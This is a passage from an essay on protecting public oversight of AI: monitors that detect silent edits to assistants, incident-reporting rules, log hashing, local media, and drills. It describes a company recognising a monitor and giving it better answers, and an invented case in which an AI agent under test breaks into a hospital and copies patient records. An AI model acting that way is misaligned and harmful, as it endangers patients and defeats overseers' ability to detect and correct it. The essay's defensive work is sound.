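Monitors such as AI Watchman are cheap enough for a country to have several, with different questions and funders. A company might try to recognise a monitor and give it better answers than everyone else. A monitor can make this harder by keeping its questions secret until the end of the year. If it publishes a hash of the list at the start of the year and the list itself at the end, the hash proves that the monitor did not choose the questions after seeing the answers.

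Volunteers can also send in answers from their own accounts, which a company would find much harder to single out. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose an assistant mentions an investigation in 80% of its answers and a hidden edit reduces this to 70%. A monitor would need about 290 answers from before the edit and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The volunteers would have to start new conversations, since their chat histories could affect the answers and might contain private information.

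Monitoring an AI's answers does not show the public what happens inside a company's test environment. Existing laws require companies to report some incidents, but mainly to government offices that keep the reports confidential. A stronger rule would require the company to notify several bodies at the same time, such as its home regulator, the government of any country affected and an independent investigator. If each had a 30% chance of suppressing the report, the chance that all three would do so is 0.3³, or 2.7%, provided that they act independently, which they might not if they answered to the same minister.

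Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, especially of unfixed weaknesses. All the recipients could therefore get a short notice giving the date, the system involved, who was affected and a hash of the full record, which would reveal any later edits. Only the investigator and the affected government would receive the full record.

The rule would still miss an incident the company never noticed. A company could reduce this gap by giving an outside body a daily hash of all its agents' logs. The body would learn nothing about the logs' contents, and the company would have to keep the original logs to satisfy a later investigator. Someone would also need to inspect how the company makes the logs, in case they were incomplete to begin with.

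### Local media, print and meetings

Public broadcasters, local newspapers and radio stations can reach people who have no reason to ask an assistant about a scandal, but they are losing money. *Building distributed media for a democratic breakdown*, an essay on American media, reports that New Jersey's public broadcaster announced it would close after funding cuts and that Seattle's said it would stop producing written journalism. About 10% of Americans have no broadband, so they cannot watch online when a rural station closes.

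The same essay gives an example of one channel backing up another. In 2025, two owners whose stations reached a quarter of ABC's audience refused to broadcast the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's return after his suspension. His opening monologue drew 17.7 million views on YouTube in the first 24 hours. But Google owns YouTube, so it would be a poor backup for a story about Google's AI.

The essay proposes preparing for broadcast censorship and a restricted internet with a weekly bundle of journalism that people could read online, share between devices or carry on a flash drive, much like Cuba's El Paquete. Editors in a country such as Switzerland would assemble it and publish a hash so that readers could detect a forged copy. International press-freedom groups would pay for it. The essay argues for starting while people can still advertise the bundle openly, which fits Chen and Yang's findings on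 habits in Beijing. There should be more than one bundle, because a small group of editors choosing everything would be a target for capture.

Print needs no app store and still works during an internet shutdown, but one large printing plant is easy to close. Occupied France had more than a thousand underground publications, partly because people used portable equipment. Few newsrooms today could print anything if their contractor refused, though schools, churches and union branches have copiers. Printing a single sheet for each of four million households would cost $200,000, assuming five cents a sheet and volunteer delivery.

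Public broadcasters bring back the problem of state capture, because a government that sets their budget each year can threaten them every year. Multi-year funding helps, as does money that citizens direct themselves, which kept independent outlets going in Hungary. Small local papers may be more vulnerable to pressure from a large local advertiser or employer than from any minister.

Meetings reach far fewer people than any of these, but everyone in the room can see who else has come. They also let people agree on what to demand, which a broadcast cannot do. They need a room that an opponent can't easily close and someone willing to be known as the organiser. Where people are afraid, the organiser is harder to find than the room.

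### Law, parallel channels or stronger institutions

People who want to protect oversight disagree about where to begin, and some would start by preventing capture through competition law and limits on what owners may do. *We Can't Let Big Tech Control Access to Information*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that whoever controls training data and infrastructure comes to control which answers people see. If so, spare channels treat only a symptom of that control. Prevention also protects people who will never install anything or change their habits.

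But the law depends on a government willing to enforce it, and that government may be the one capturing the channels, as in Orbán's Hungary. Applying the law to companies can also be slow. A paper by Vermeulen and Lemoine set out ways to designate ChatGPT three years before the Commission designated it.

Others prefer to build parallel channels, because these need no permission from whoever has captured the main ones. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, agree that decentralising the technology may help to prevent capture, but argue that it is not enough, because decentralised systems tend to reproduce existing inequalities unless the communities that depend on them help to design and run them. A more basic limit is that parallel channels can spread evidence but cannot make a company hand it over.

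Courts, legislatures and inspectors can serve as spare channels for overseeing AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI systems as a new centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes separated powers and many overlapping authorities to keep it in check. The Post Office case supports this emphasis on institutions, because the fullest account of Horizon came from a court and a public inquiry. However, the paper says its proposals presuppose a liberal democracy. Courts can be bought, as in Peru, and even honest ones need someone to publicise their findings.

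Whether to rely on inspectors or parallel channels depends largely on who is likely to capture the existing channels. If it is a company in a country with working courts, an inspector who can demand the logs is more useful than any number of new apps. If it is a government that controls the inspectors, parallel channels are more useful, especially those it can't easily tax, license or switch off. Nobody can be sure which danger will come first, and both institutions and parallel channels take years to build, so there is a good argument for funding some of each now. Competition law also helps by keeping the number of separate owners high, which gives a would-be captor more people to buy or threaten.

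### Three failures in an invented country

Belmora has eight million adults and three AI assistants, Alto, Brio and Cora. Each belongs to a different company, but Alto and Brio run on the same cloud and all three were trained on similar text. A public broadcaster depends on a grant that the government sets every year. An independent archive saves web pages on servers in the capital.

During a test, an Alto agent breaks into a hospital and copies patients' records. The hospital keeps its server logs and posts a short notice, which the archive saves. A technician tells a reporter at the broadcaster about the break-in.

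Suppose first that the government, which has bought Alto for every hospital, orders all five channels to remove the story on grounds of patient security. The channels stop spreading the story that evening, because one order covers them all. They stop preserving the evidence a few days later, when the archive deletes its copy. Adding a fourth assistant would not have helped, because it would have received the same order. A second archive abroad would preserve the evidence but would not spread the story.

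Forty local newspapers and radio stations with separate owners and paying audiences would help most. The order would bind them too, but the government would have to enforce it against each one separately. If the outlets together reach 2.4 million adults and half of the outlets obey, the rest still reach about 1.2 million, or 15% of adults, which is less than the quarter in the specification. That may still be enough to make the broadcaster look foolish for saying nothing, as the Kouri tape did to Peru's bribed channels.

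Suppose there is no order, but Alto's developer quietly changes retrieval so that the assistant ignores the hospital's notice. The share of its answers that mention the break-in falls from 70% to 20%. Recording fails first, because nobody has kept Alto's earlier answers, so nobody can prove they changed. Brio and Cora may still mention the break-in, but most of Alto's users have no reason to ask them. The most useful addition is a monitor. If it queries Alto 20 times a day, it will find about 14 mentions the day before the change and about four the day after. Local newspapers could then publish the comparison, but they probably would not have discovered the change themselves.

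In the third case, patients plan a march and the government cuts internet and mobile service in the capital for three days. The assistants stop working and nobody can reach the archive, though its files are safe. People can still film the police. The ability to act together fails first, because the organisers can't tell anyone when the police close the square. A mesh network would help people already in the crowd, as it did in Delhi. For everyone else, the best addition is a cheap one, a plan made beforehand, such as meeting at the nearest library at six each evening, with changes posted on its door.

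If Belmora could afford only one large addition, the local newsrooms would be the best choice. They help directly against the order, and they can publish what a monitor finds and keep printing or broadcasting during the shutdown. The monitor and the meeting plan are cheap enough to add as well.

The ranking changes if the hospital kept no logs. Only Alto's developer would then know about the break-in, so even forty newspapers could not report it. Belmora would need an inspector with the power to demand the developer's records, and perhaps an employee willing to tell the inspector which ones to ask for.

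### Testing the channels with a drill

Belmora's libraries, universities and newsrooms could test their spare channels each year. An organiser would place a harmless, clearly labelled test notice in one institution's records without telling the others the date. The others would have to find the notice, confirm it, store it and get it to the public without using the main assistants or social networks. On the second day, they would also put their phones in flight mode.

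The organiser would time each task. Two bodies should confirm the notice separately, and copies in two countries should match its hash. After 48 hours, interviewers would ask 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they had heard the notice and whether they thought most of their neighbours had. A sample of that size would estimate each share to within about three percentage points. The question about neighbours measures common knowledge, which could be low even if most people had heard the notice. The organiser could also count how many people came to the agreed meeting places.

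A separate exercise would test whether monitors can detect silent changes to an AI assistant. An AI company would alter its assistant's answers on a trivial subject, such as the history of a local bridge, on a date sealed with a notary. Monitors would not know the subject or the date. They would score points for finding the change quickly and lose points for false alarms. If companies refused to take part, a university could run the exercise on an open-weight model behind an ordinary chat page.

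Drills have risks and limits. A government that watched one could learn which channels to close, so the organisers should publish the times and failures but keep the couriers' names and the location of spare equipment secret. False notices would damage trust in real ones, so every test notice should say that it is a test. Volunteers who carry a flash drive across town for a drill may refuse when they could go to prison for it, so a good result shows only that the channels can work when nobody is threatening the people who run them.
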